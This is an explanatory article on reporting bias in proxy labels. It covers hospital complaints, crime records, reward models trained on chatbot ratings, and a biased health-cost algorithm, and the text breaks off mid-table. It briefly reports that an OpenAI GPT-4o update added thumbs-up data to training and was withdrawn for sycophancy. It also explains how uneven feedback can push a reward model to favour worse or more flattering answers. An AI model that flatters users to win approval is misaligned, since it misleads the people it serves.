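# Proxy labels and reporting bias in human feedback used to train AI

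## What proxy labels are and how human feedback becomes a training signal

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "spam" for an email. A proxy label stands in for something nobody can observe directly. A hospital may treat a complaint as a sign of a failure in care, and a chatbot developer may treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. But some people complain more readily than others, and some failures provoke more complaints than others, so the label reflects both what happened and how likely people were to report it, and a model trained on the label learns both. This distortion, called reporting bias, matters to chatbot developers because they train their systems partly on people's feedback on the answers.

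### Judging doctors by complaints

Many American hospitals use patients' complaints to decide which doctors to speak to. The Patient Advocacy Reporting System (PARS) codes and adds up the unsolicited complaints that patients and families bring to a hospital. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *PARS program*, the totals are used to identify high-risk clinicians, and trained colleagues then discuss the problem with them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2023) reported that about 200 health systems and practice groups use PARS. The same report describes a study of 9,340 early-career doctors, in which 75% scored zero in their first year of practice and 3.4% scored 21 or more.

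Some evidence supports scoring doctors by patient complaints. Vanderbilt's researchers found that doctors whom patients saw as disrespectful faced more malpractice claims, and that their patients had more avoidable surgical complications. A score of zero is harder to interpret. A complaint is recorded only if something goes wrong, the patient notices and decides to speak up, and someone in the office writes it down. The file looks the same whichever of these steps is missing.

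In England, most cases of poor care are lost when the patient decides whether to complain. *A pain to complain* (2025), a report by Healthwatch, which represents patients there, describes a YouGov survey of 2,650 adults who had experienced poor care from the National Health Service (NHS) in the past year. In that survey, 56% took no action and 9% made a formal complaint. Of those who did not complain, 34% believed that the NHS would not use their complaint to improve anything, and 30% thought it would not see their concern as serious enough. The missing complaints are therefore not a random sample, because people who distrust the NHS are less likely to complain, and people with milder grievances probably are too.

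Recording can fail separately from reporting. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes the public's reporting of a crime from the police's recording of it. It cites earlier research on Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. The police database would understate crime in both communities.

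Suppose that a hospital ward has 100 episodes of poor care in a year and that 9% of them lead to a complaint. The manager sees nine complaints. If patients on the next ward are half as ready to complain, that ward needs 200 episodes to produce the same nine. Leaving aside complaints about care that was in fact fine, the expected count is

$$\text{complaints} = N \times p \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $p$ the share who received poor care and $r$ the chance that a case of poor care leaves a record. The manager knows $N$ and the count but neither $p$ nor $r$, and further years of complaints will not separate them. Statisticians would say that $p$ is not identifiable here, meaning that nobody could work it out from these data however much of them there was. Healthwatch got an estimate of $r$ only by going round the complaints system and asking people. A small set of cases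 for which someone measures the true quantity carefully, ideally drawn at random, is a reference sample. The poll comes close to being one, though it still relies on patients' own view of what counts as poor care.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. The NHS received 256,777 written complaints in 2024-25, 24% more than ten years before, according to Healthwatch's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025). Care may have got worse, the NHS may have treated more people, or patients may have become more willing to complain. Proxy drift is a change over time in the relation between a label and what it stands for.

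### Definitions

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the notation needed for the rest of this subject. The target, $Y^*$, is the quantity that people care about but usually cannot observe, such as whether care was poor or whether an answer served the person who asked. The proxy label, $Y$, is the recorded stand-in that a model learns to predict. The reporting rate, $r$, is the probability that a case leaves a record. Differential reporting means that reporting rates differ between groups, topics or outcomes when the target is the same, as on the two wards.

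Label bias is a broader term. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define it as a systematic mismatch between target and label that differs across groups. In symbols, there is label bias if for some group $g$

$$P(Y = Y^* \mid G = g) \neq P(Y = Y^* \mid G \neq g),$$

that is, if the label agrees with the target more often for members of the group than for everyone else, or less often. The formula is narrower than the verbal definition. Imagine moderators who mislabel 10% of the posts from each of two communities, always too harshly for one and always too leniently for the other. The label agrees with the target 90% of the time in both, so the inequality fails, yet a model trained on these labels will learn to treat the communities differently. The verbal definition is the safer one to keep in mind.

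Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because its definition refers to a target that the data do not contain. For example, a record of who earns more than $50,000 may be accurate about income, but it becomes a biased label when someone uses it to stand for skill.

### Three ways for a label to go wrong

Even a carefully recorded label can measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues call this a construct gap. Their main example is a US healthcare algorithm whose designers used health costs as the label for health needs.

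A label can also measure the right thing, but less accurately for some people. Li and colleagues cite research in which pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Human annotators can also be less accurate for some groups. For example, they are more likely to mark a tweet as offensive when it is in African American English. Li and colleagues put human judgement in a separate category, but the effect on a model trained on the labels is much the same, because the errors are more common for one group.

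Some cases may have no label. Guerdan and colleagues note that a court that wants to predict re-arrest can observe it only among defendants released on bail; nobody knows what the others would have done. This is the selective labels problem. It is hardest to deal with when a label's absence depends on the missing value, which statisticians call data missing not at random. This happens with complaints if patients report large failures but not small ones.

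One label can have all of these faults. A complaint may concern a doctor's manner when the hospital wants to measure safety, the clerk may record some patients' complaints more accurately than others', and most complaints never reach the hospital. Hospitals add another error when they treat the absence of a complaint as a zero, because the zero looks like a measurement and hides the gap in the data.

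Collecting more data, the usual remedy in machine learning, fixes only some faults. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other trains a model to predict the suitability of job candidates, using ratings that people gave candidates as labels. The model underrates women, and adding more examples of women does not help. The labels record human assessments rather than actual qualifications, so the new ones carry the same prejudice as the old.

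Li and colleagues tested something similar using US census records in which about a third of men but only a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. They created an artificial target by switching women's labels to positive until the two rates matched, then let an algorithm choose which records to label next, with fairness between the sexes as one of its criteria. As the labels came in, the gap in accuracy between men and women narrowed when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the artificial target. Because the researchers built in the bias themselves, the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. They found the same pattern in 1,471 Twitter posts with real annotators, though for each post they deliberately used the available annotator with the largest disparity between dialects.

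### How feedback trains a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains this model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, before applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that score well. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

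In the classic method of collecting human judgements, which Lambert details in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person converses with a model, receives two answers to the same message and chooses the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. Some early projects let people rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but still reduced each record to a winner and a loser for training. Both answers may be wrong, and the record shows only which one the person preferred.

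Companies also gather feedback inside their products. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from users' behaviour, such as copying an answer, rephrasing the question or leaving. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, and some training methods can use these ratings directly, but comparisons between answers remain more common.

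Nobody can collect a human judgement on every answer that a model writes during training, so developers build a substitute. The reward model is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The idea is that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another is its share of their combined strength. If answer $A$ has score $s_A$ and strength $e^{s_A}$, and likewise for $B$, then

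$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, while an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score has no meaning on its own.

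To fit the reward model, as Lambert explains, developers adjust it until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is

$$-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}).$$

A reward model that scores both answers in a pair equally has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores that answer two points lower. This calculation does not use the target $Y^*$. If people pick the longer of two equally useful answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model will give the longer answer a bonus of about one point, because that reproduces their choices. Anything that regularly influences people's choices, or determines whose choices enter the data, affects the score.

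The developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads most of these answers. In practice the reward model is one signal among several, and OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture for a course on the subject, Lambert stresses that developers fit the reward model to predict preferences but then use it for a different job, producing a good chatbot.

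### Paid raters and users who volunteer

The pipeline treats all choices the same, but they come from two quite different groups. Paid raters must answer every case they are assigned, and they can't report a tie if the scale has an even number of points. Their reporting rate is therefore close to one by design, so the bias to look for is in their judgements, in who was hired and in which prompts the company sent them.

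Users choose whether to rate an answer, and their choice may depend on how good the answer was, so it helps to split the reporting rate in two. The probability that a user rates a good answer is $r_+$, and the probability that a user rates a bad one is $r_-$. Their ratio, $k = r_-/r_+$, is the complaint ratio. If users rate 5% of bad answers and 1% of good ones, $k$ is 5. For paid raters who rate every answer, $k$ is 1.

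Paid raters and users also judge answers by different standards. A company that buys preference data agrees on detailed instructions with the supplier, and Lambert describes documents full of corner cases and priorities. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and part of the early data is wasted while the two sides settle what they mean by a good answer. Users get no instructions, so a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false or that it was true but unwelcome. However, users know why they asked the question, while paid raters often have to guess. It is unsettled whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert's lecture lists the differences between paid and volunteer raters among the field's open questions.

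Some cases fall between the two. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, which yields a proper comparison, but only from users who choose to answer. Lambert adds that, depending on the application, these votes may be used to train later models or only to help the company compare its existing ones.

### Human ratings beside AI judges and automatic checks

Reward can also come from sources other than human ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code against tests. Lambert's 2026 lecture describes preferences as a fallback for questions with no right answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder. Developers can also have another AI model judge these questions. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF do this because human data are expensive and hard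 to buy well. He also writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that people outside the companies don't know the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest ones.

OpenAI's documents support his point about secrecy. In May 2025 the company listed what its reward signals try to capture, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. It also disclosed that an update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days, had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals. It did not publish how much weight it gave each signal.

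The 2026 disclosures are broader but vaguer about ratings. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5.6 partly on information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) confirms that the company used data from people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It also lists synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, and material created by vendors and experienced professionals. It gives no figure for ratings and does not specify whether the interactions included thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In its account of training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but does not mention human ratings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company "increasingly" uses synthetic data in some of its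 training.

Companies also use human judgement after training, to decide which model to release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models, also sells such comparisons to companies. It reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell them.

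## What theory shows about labels that depend on who reports

A company that uses ratings to train a chatbot, or to choose between two versions of it, has to generalize from the few answers people rated to the many they didn't. Simple algebra shows when this fails.

### Reports and silence

Some systems record only one kind of event, such as a complaint, a diagnosis or a click on a copy button. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the event of interest happened and 0 if it did not, and let $R$ be 1 if the person involved would report such an event and 0 if not. The label is then

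$$Y = Y^* \times R.$$

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to reward models that learn from copying and similar user behaviour. When the log records no copying, the answer may have been bad, or it may have been good but shown to someone who never copies anything.

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups suffer some harm, and 60% of the victims in group A report it but only 30% of those in group B. The recorded rates are 6% and 3%, and a model that learns from the records will treat group A as twice as likely to suffer harm. Uneven reporting can also hide a real difference. If the true rate in group B were 20%, its recorded rate would be 6%, the same as group A's. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, give intimate partner violence as a case where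 this could happen, since doctors diagnose only about 25% of cases and the share varies between racial groups.

The equation assumes that nobody reports a harm that did not happen. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, drop that assumption and give each group two reporting rates, one for people who suffered the harm and one for people who did not. If 10% of a group suffer harm, 30% of them report it and 2% of the others file a report, then 4.8% of the group report. More than a third of those reports are false. When harm is rare, false reports can make up a large part of the record even if few unharmed people file them.

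### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users can report success as well as failure. Suppose that a chatbot gives $N$ answers, that a share $q$ of them are good, and that people who rate a good answer always click thumbs-up and people who rate a bad one always click thumbs-down. With the rating probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ for good and bad answers, the expected counts are $Nqr_+$ thumbs-up and $N(1-q)r_-$ thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is therefore

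$$\frac{Nqr_+}{Nqr_+ + N(1-q)r_-} = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)k},$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by $Nr_+$, and $k = r_-/r_+$ is the complaint ratio. The number of answers drops out, and so does the overall level of response. A low response rate is therefore harmless to the percentage in itself, though it makes it noisier. If 1% of users rate, and they rate good and bad answers equally often, the approval figure is right on average. If half of them rate but $k$ is 5, it is badly wrong.

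The same formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the share of good answers divided by the share of bad ones:

$$\text{observed odds} = \frac{\text{true odds}}{k}.$$

In a hypothetical example, two groups of users have 1,000 chats each with a chatbot, and 80% of the answers in each group are good. Users in both groups give a thumbs-up to 2% of the good answers. Users in group A give a thumbs-down to 10% of the bad answers, while users in group B do so for only 2%. Group A produces 16 thumbs-up (2% of 800) and 20 thumbs-down (10% of 200), so its approval is 16 out of 36, or 44%. Group B produces 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so its approval is 80%, even though the chatbot served both groups equally well.

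A developer looking at group A's 36 ratings could reasonably conclude that the chatbot serves these users badly. If only 44% of the answers were good and users rated 3.6% of all answers, good or bad, the expected counts would be the same. So would they be under many other combinations:

| Share of good answers ($q$) | Good answers rated ($r_+$) | Bad answers rated ($r_-$) | Complaint ratio ($k$) | Expected ratings |
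|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 0.3 | 16 up, 20 down |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1 | 16 up, 20 down |
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 5 | 16 up, 20 down |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40% | 24 | 16 up, 20 down |

There are three unknowns and only two counts. Without an assumption about who rates, the counts show only that at least 16 answers were good and at least 20 were bad, so the true share of good answers is between 1.6% and 98%. Ten times as many chats would give about 160 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, but the range would stay the same.

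$k$ is above 1 in some settings and below 1 in others. On eBay it was far below 1. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins in 2002. About 99% of the ratings that buyers left were positive, but they estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. If no dissatisfied buyer left a positive rating, these figures imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers left feedback and about 3% of dissatisfied ones did, which makes $k$ about 0.04. Sellers could also rate buyers, and the researchers found that a bad rating made a bad rating in return more likely. They also found that very dissatisfied traders left feedback more often than mildly dissatisfied ones, so using a single $k$ is a simplification.

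Satisfied people may be more likely to answer surveys, even about chatbots, which do not retaliate. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) describes a model that predicted satisfaction from the transcripts of customer support sessions. Its average prediction was 3.62 for the 537 sessions in which the customer returned a survey and 2.91 for the 8,343 in which the customer did not. The researchers could check the predictions only where a rating existed, so the lower average is reliable only if the model works as well for customers who did not return a survey.

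If dissatisfied users are more likely to leave, a survey of the remaining users will overstate satisfaction even when everyone answers honestly. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates the effect for a voice assistant that satisfies 60% of its users. If dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back in the next period, a survey of active users will put satisfaction at 68%.

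### What it takes to identify the true rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease counts. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) models the recorded cases of tuberculosis in Brazil as a count whose average is the true rate multiplied by the probability of reporting. As with the hospital complaints, the counts alone cannot separate the two. More data about each region may not help. If poor regions record fewer cases than expected, poverty might be affecting the disease or the clinics' ability to detect it, and the paper shows that the model alone cannot determine which. The researchers therefore add outside information about the average reporting rate. For Brazil, they had estimates from separate studies, which put detection at 84% to 91% from 2012 to 2014.

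Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove that the course of an epidemic does not reveal the missing cases in a standard epidemic model. Even a constant level of under-reporting can leave no trace in the usual observations, although infections slow down as people become immune, and an outbreak that fades while few people seem to have been ill might be expected to point to many hidden cases. Researchers therefore have to measure the true number of infections another way, for instance by testing blood donors or a large random sample.

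The eBay study separated satisfaction from reporting without a survey, because the two people in each sale could rate each other. Dellarocas and Wood counted how often each combination of ratings occurred, including sales where one or both sides stayed silent. There were 25 combinations once they included who rated first, which gave them enough equations to solve for both the traders' satisfaction and their reporting habits, assuming traders did not strategically misreport. The calculation required data on when traders stayed silent, which eBay did not publish at the time. A chatbot developer knows how many answers went unrated but has no second party whose ratings could be used in the same way.

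Assumptions can sometimes do the work of missing data. Shanmugam and Pierson show that it is possible to recover how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, though not how common it is in either, under three assumptions:

- nobody receives a false diagnosis;
- within each group, every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis;
- people with the same symptoms have the same chance of having the condition, whichever group they belong to.

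Under these assumptions, if doctors record the condition twice as often in group A as in group B among patients with identical symptoms, the difference must come from diagnosis and can be divided out. The resulting estimator understates the gap between groups if the third assumption fails in one plausible way.

These assumptions are hard to accept for chatbots. The second fails whenever people report serious failures more readily than small ones. For the third, equal symptoms would correspond to the same prompt and the same answer, so the assumption would be that an answer serves both groups equally well. Developers often want to find out whether that is true.

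Dai and colleagues assume less and get a bound instead of an estimate. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average. Then its true risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average. The limit of 1.25 has to come from outside the reports.

### What a reward model learns from uneven feedback

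When developers pool feedback from groups that report at different rates, each group influences training in proportion to the number of ratings it gives, not its size. In Dai and colleagues' formula, a group's share of the reports equals its share of the population times its reporting rate, divided by the average reporting rate. If two equally large groups respond to 4% and 1% of requests for feedback, the average is 2.5% and they supply 80% and 20% of the data.

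Now suppose that the chatbot shows people pairs of answers, and that group A, which responds to 4% of the requests, prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time, while group B prefers it 30% of the time. If each person counted equally, there would be no overall preference for either length. But group A supplies 80% of the comparisons, so the shorter answer wins 62% of them ($0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$), and a Bradley–Terry reward model will score it about half a point higher. This happens even though every recorded choice was honest, and even if $k$ is 1 in both groups. A chatbot trained on this score will write shorter answers for everyone unless the reward model can tell the groups apart.

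If a developer rewards the chance of a positive click and counts silence as zero, training can favour a worse answer because its satisfied users click more often. Suppose one answer satisfies 90% of users, of whom 0.1% click thumbs-up, and another satisfies 70%, of whom 0.5% click. The chance of a thumbs-up is 0.09% for the better answer and 0.35% for the worse one, so training that maximises clicks will favour the worse one. These rates are invented, but Wang and colleagues describe how such differences could arise. Users may copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they liked it. A reward model trained on copying would then favour text that people want to reuse elsewhere.

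Using thumbs-down as well and ignoring the silences avoids this particular trap, and here the odds formula gives some good news. Reward models that learn from single ratings commonly work with the logarithm of the odds, and

$$\log(\text{observed odds}) = \log(\text{true odds}) - \log k.$$

If $k$ is the same for every answer, every score shifts by the same amount. Approval is then wrong as a measure of quality, but the order of the answers and the differences between their scores are still correct, so training loses only the information in the missing ratings.

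Comparisons between answers become misleading when $k$ varies. If users are five times as likely to rate bad answers as good ones on medical questions, but equally likely to rate both on cooking, the medical answers lose 1.6 points for a reason unrelated to their quality. An answer that satisfies 90% of users gets 64% approval when $k$ is 5, while an answer that satisfies 70% gets 70% approval when $k$ is 1. Comparing answers only within a topic would remove the effect of differences in $k$ between topics. It would not help if $k$ depends on something about the answer itself, such as its tone, because training changes tone.

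### Which errors more data removes

Ratings can also be wrong one by one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, describe this with two error rates for each answer: $\mu$, the probability that the feedback on a good answer comes out as bad, and $\nu$, the probability that the feedback on a bad answer comes out as good. If a share $q$ of users are truly satisfied, the share of positive feedback is

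$$(1-\mu-\nu)\,q + \nu.$$

The report-only equation is a special case in which $\nu$ is zero and $\mu$ is the chance that a satisfied user stays silent. Consider answer A, which satisfies 80% of users, and answer B, which satisfies 60%:

| Type of error | Positive feedback on A | Positive feedback on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| Random: 10% of all labels flip | 74% | 58% |
| Outcome-dependent: 40% of good labels turn bad | 48% | 36% |
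| Group-dependent: 40% of good labels turn bad among A's users, 10% among B's | 48% | 54% |

On average, random error narrows the measured gap between the two answers but keeps them in order. A small sample may get the order wrong by chance, but collecting more labels fixes that. On a scale where the errors average zero, more labels also recover the right values.

Outcome-dependent error also preserves the order if the rates are the same for all answers and $\mu + \nu$ is less than 1. However, the levels are wrong, and collecting more labels does not correct them. A model that must classify each answer as good or bad by its most common label will classify answer A as bad, even with a million labels.

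When label error depends on the group, the order of two answers can reverse, and more data then makes a developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 labels on each answer, the developer might dismiss the gap between 48% and 54% as chance, but with 10,000 on each, they would be confident that B is better.

Pan and colleagues prove in general that the average loss on the recorded labels equals the average loss on the true labels plus an extra term. This term is the average of each case's error rate multiplied by the difference between the loss on the wrong label and the loss on the right one, so it does not shrink as the dataset grows. Where the error rate is high, training mostly pushes the model towards the wrong label. They also point out that the error rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and their correction method requires a small set of clean labels.

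Their account depends on there being one right answer. In their main example, one reply gives practical help and the other gives reassurance. They treat the practical reply as the true preference, so they count an annotator who chooses reassurance as a source of noise. If people want different things, even clean labels won't settle which reply is better until someone decides whose preferences the target should represent.

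A health survey provides a real example of label error that varies by group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used data on 18,000 Americans who had all been offered the same blood test for diabetes, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk in every racial group, relative to a label that included the blood test. The shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model had race as an input. The researchers suggest that unequal access to doctors partly explains this. Including race made the model better at predicting who would be diagnosed, which is not the same as predicting who is ill.

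### Measurement comes before prediction

Guerdan and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss such errors. They divide a predictive system into two parts. A measurement model turns the available records into a stand-in for the target, and a prediction model learns to predict that stand-in. Developers can test the prediction model by checking its accuracy on data held back from training. They cannot test the measurement model this way, or learn it from past data, because the records do not contain the target.

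Developers who use a thumbs-up as it stands are adopting a measurement model, often without noticing. They assume that the proxy equals the outcome it stands for, or $Y = Y^*$. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that all rest on this assumption. They recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, which is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. An oracle for thumbs would predict 44% approval in one group and 80% in the other, matching the ratings, even though both groups received equally good answers.

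Their causal diagram shows where errors can enter. Measurement error, the gap between target and proxy, can arise in any system. Four more problems arise when the decision that the system informs also affects the outcome:

- *Intervention effects*: a decision changes the result, as when treatment makes a high-risk patient look safe in the records.
- *Selective labels*: the difficulty with re-arrest and bail described earlier.
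- *Selection bias*: past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are scarce in the outcome data.
- *Confounding*: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as what a social worker heard on the phone.

Guerdan and colleagues limit their framework to predictive models, excluding text generation and reinforcement learning. But chatbot feedback depends on past decisions in a similar way. A user can rate only the answer the chatbot gave, and nobody knows how that user would have reacted to a different one.

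### When extra labels or inputs make predictions worse

In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, new labels narrowed the recorded gap between men and women while the gap on an artificial target widened. Better prediction cannot fix this kind of measurement error. The researchers tried five ways of choosing which records to label, including picking them at random, and report a similar pattern for all of them. This is probably because the errors all concerned women, so each new batch of labels helped the model predict more precisely how rarely women had a positive label.

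Developers rely on checks against recorded labels, but in two cases these gave the opposite result from checks against the artificial target. The model was less accurate for men when judged by the recorded labels, but less accurate for women when judged by the target. A method that uses the recorded labels to automatically send help to the worse-off group would therefore have helped men. The method that asks for labels where the model is least certain looked fairest on the recorded labels but was the least fair on the target. These runs used at most 200 labels, and the results are a reason to ask how labels came about when collecting data, not a reason to avoid collecting it.

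Extra inputs can also do harm when a model learns from a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Many designers of risk scores give their models all the available information because they assume that a useless input will do no harm. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrest when the court wants to know about crime.

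If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend in future. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained to predict arrests therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

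The theorem compares a simple model, which predicts the proxy from inputs $X$, with a fuller model that also uses $Z$. Both are the best possible predictors of the proxy from their inputs. Measured against the target, their mean squared errors differ by

$$\text{error}_{X,Z} - \text{error}_{X} = V - 2C.$$

Here $V$ is the additional variance in the proxy that $Z$ explains, which is never negative. $C$ is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the target among cases with the same $X$. If $C$ is zero or negative, the fuller model cannot be better, and it is worse if $Z$ changes its predictions.

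Adding an input can increase a model's error even when the model correctly predicts which group has the higher rate. Suppose that half of the people with the same record live in heavily policed areas. The fuller model gives them a 40% chance of arrest and gives the others 20%, while the simple model gives everyone 30%. The fuller model therefore moves each prediction by 10 points, so $V$ is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If people in the heavily policed areas actually offend more often, by 4 percentage points, $C$ is $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$, and the fuller model's error is higher by 0.006. It has the lower error only if the true difference exceeds 10 points, which is half the difference it predicts.

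When the proxy is the target plus independent random noise, $C$ equals $V$ and the difference becomes $-V$, so more information helps, as in the usual theory. The researchers also give a simpler sufficient condition for leaving out a single extra input that enters the prediction linearly. The condition is that, among cases with the same $X$, the input's average covariance with the target is zero or has the opposite sign to its average covariance with the proxy. A developer can calculate the covariance with the proxy but usually has to assume the covariance with the target.

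The researchers illustrate the difficulty with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on the same data plus whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody can observe all crimes, the researchers simulated future offending under different assumptions about its link to the district. The simpler model was better when the link was negative, and the fuller model was better when it was sufficiently positive. A court cannot determine from the arrest records which assumption is true, so it cannot use the experiment to choose between the models.

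Their healthcare test is stronger evidence because it measures need more directly. It used a synthetic version of the data behind the US algorithm that took health costs as its label for health needs. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and the other on 128, which left out past costs and demographics. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have put on a care programme. The model with fewer inputs would have enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it would also have enrolled more Black patients.

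Sensitive inputs sometimes improve predictions, so developers should not always remove them. In the diabetes study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a model whose label included the blood test predicted better when it used patients' race as an input. Leaving race out would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. Whether an input helps depends on the label. To find out, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small subset of cases, even if there are too few to train on.

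Choosing which inputs to leave out is harder with a reward model than with a risk score. A designer can remove a single input from a risk score, but a reward model's input is the whole prompt and answer. The wording that suggests who is asking, and how likely they are to click a feedback button, is often also needed to judge whether the answer is good.

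## Studies of institutional records: who complains, who seeks care and who gets written up

Most institutional records begin when somebody decides to act, such as when a patient makes an appointment, a victim calls the police or an officer writes a ticket. To separate how often something happened from how often people acted on it, some researchers have found another measure of the same events, and others have made an assumption that can take the place of a second measure.

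### Health costs as a label for illness

Health costs record only the care that patients sought and received. In one well-documented case, a US algorithm used these costs as its label for health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records for 2013 to 2015. Health systems use such scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. At this hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% were selected automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider the programme for patients with scores in the top 45%.

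The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who checked the predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

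Both results can be true because Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 for patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but the data do not show how much each contributes.

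The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how the bias affected who got places on the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients went from 17.7% to 46.5% of those automatically selected. A better algorithm might not achieve the same rise, because the simulation sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance.

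Retraining gives a more realistic idea of what a different label can do. The researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
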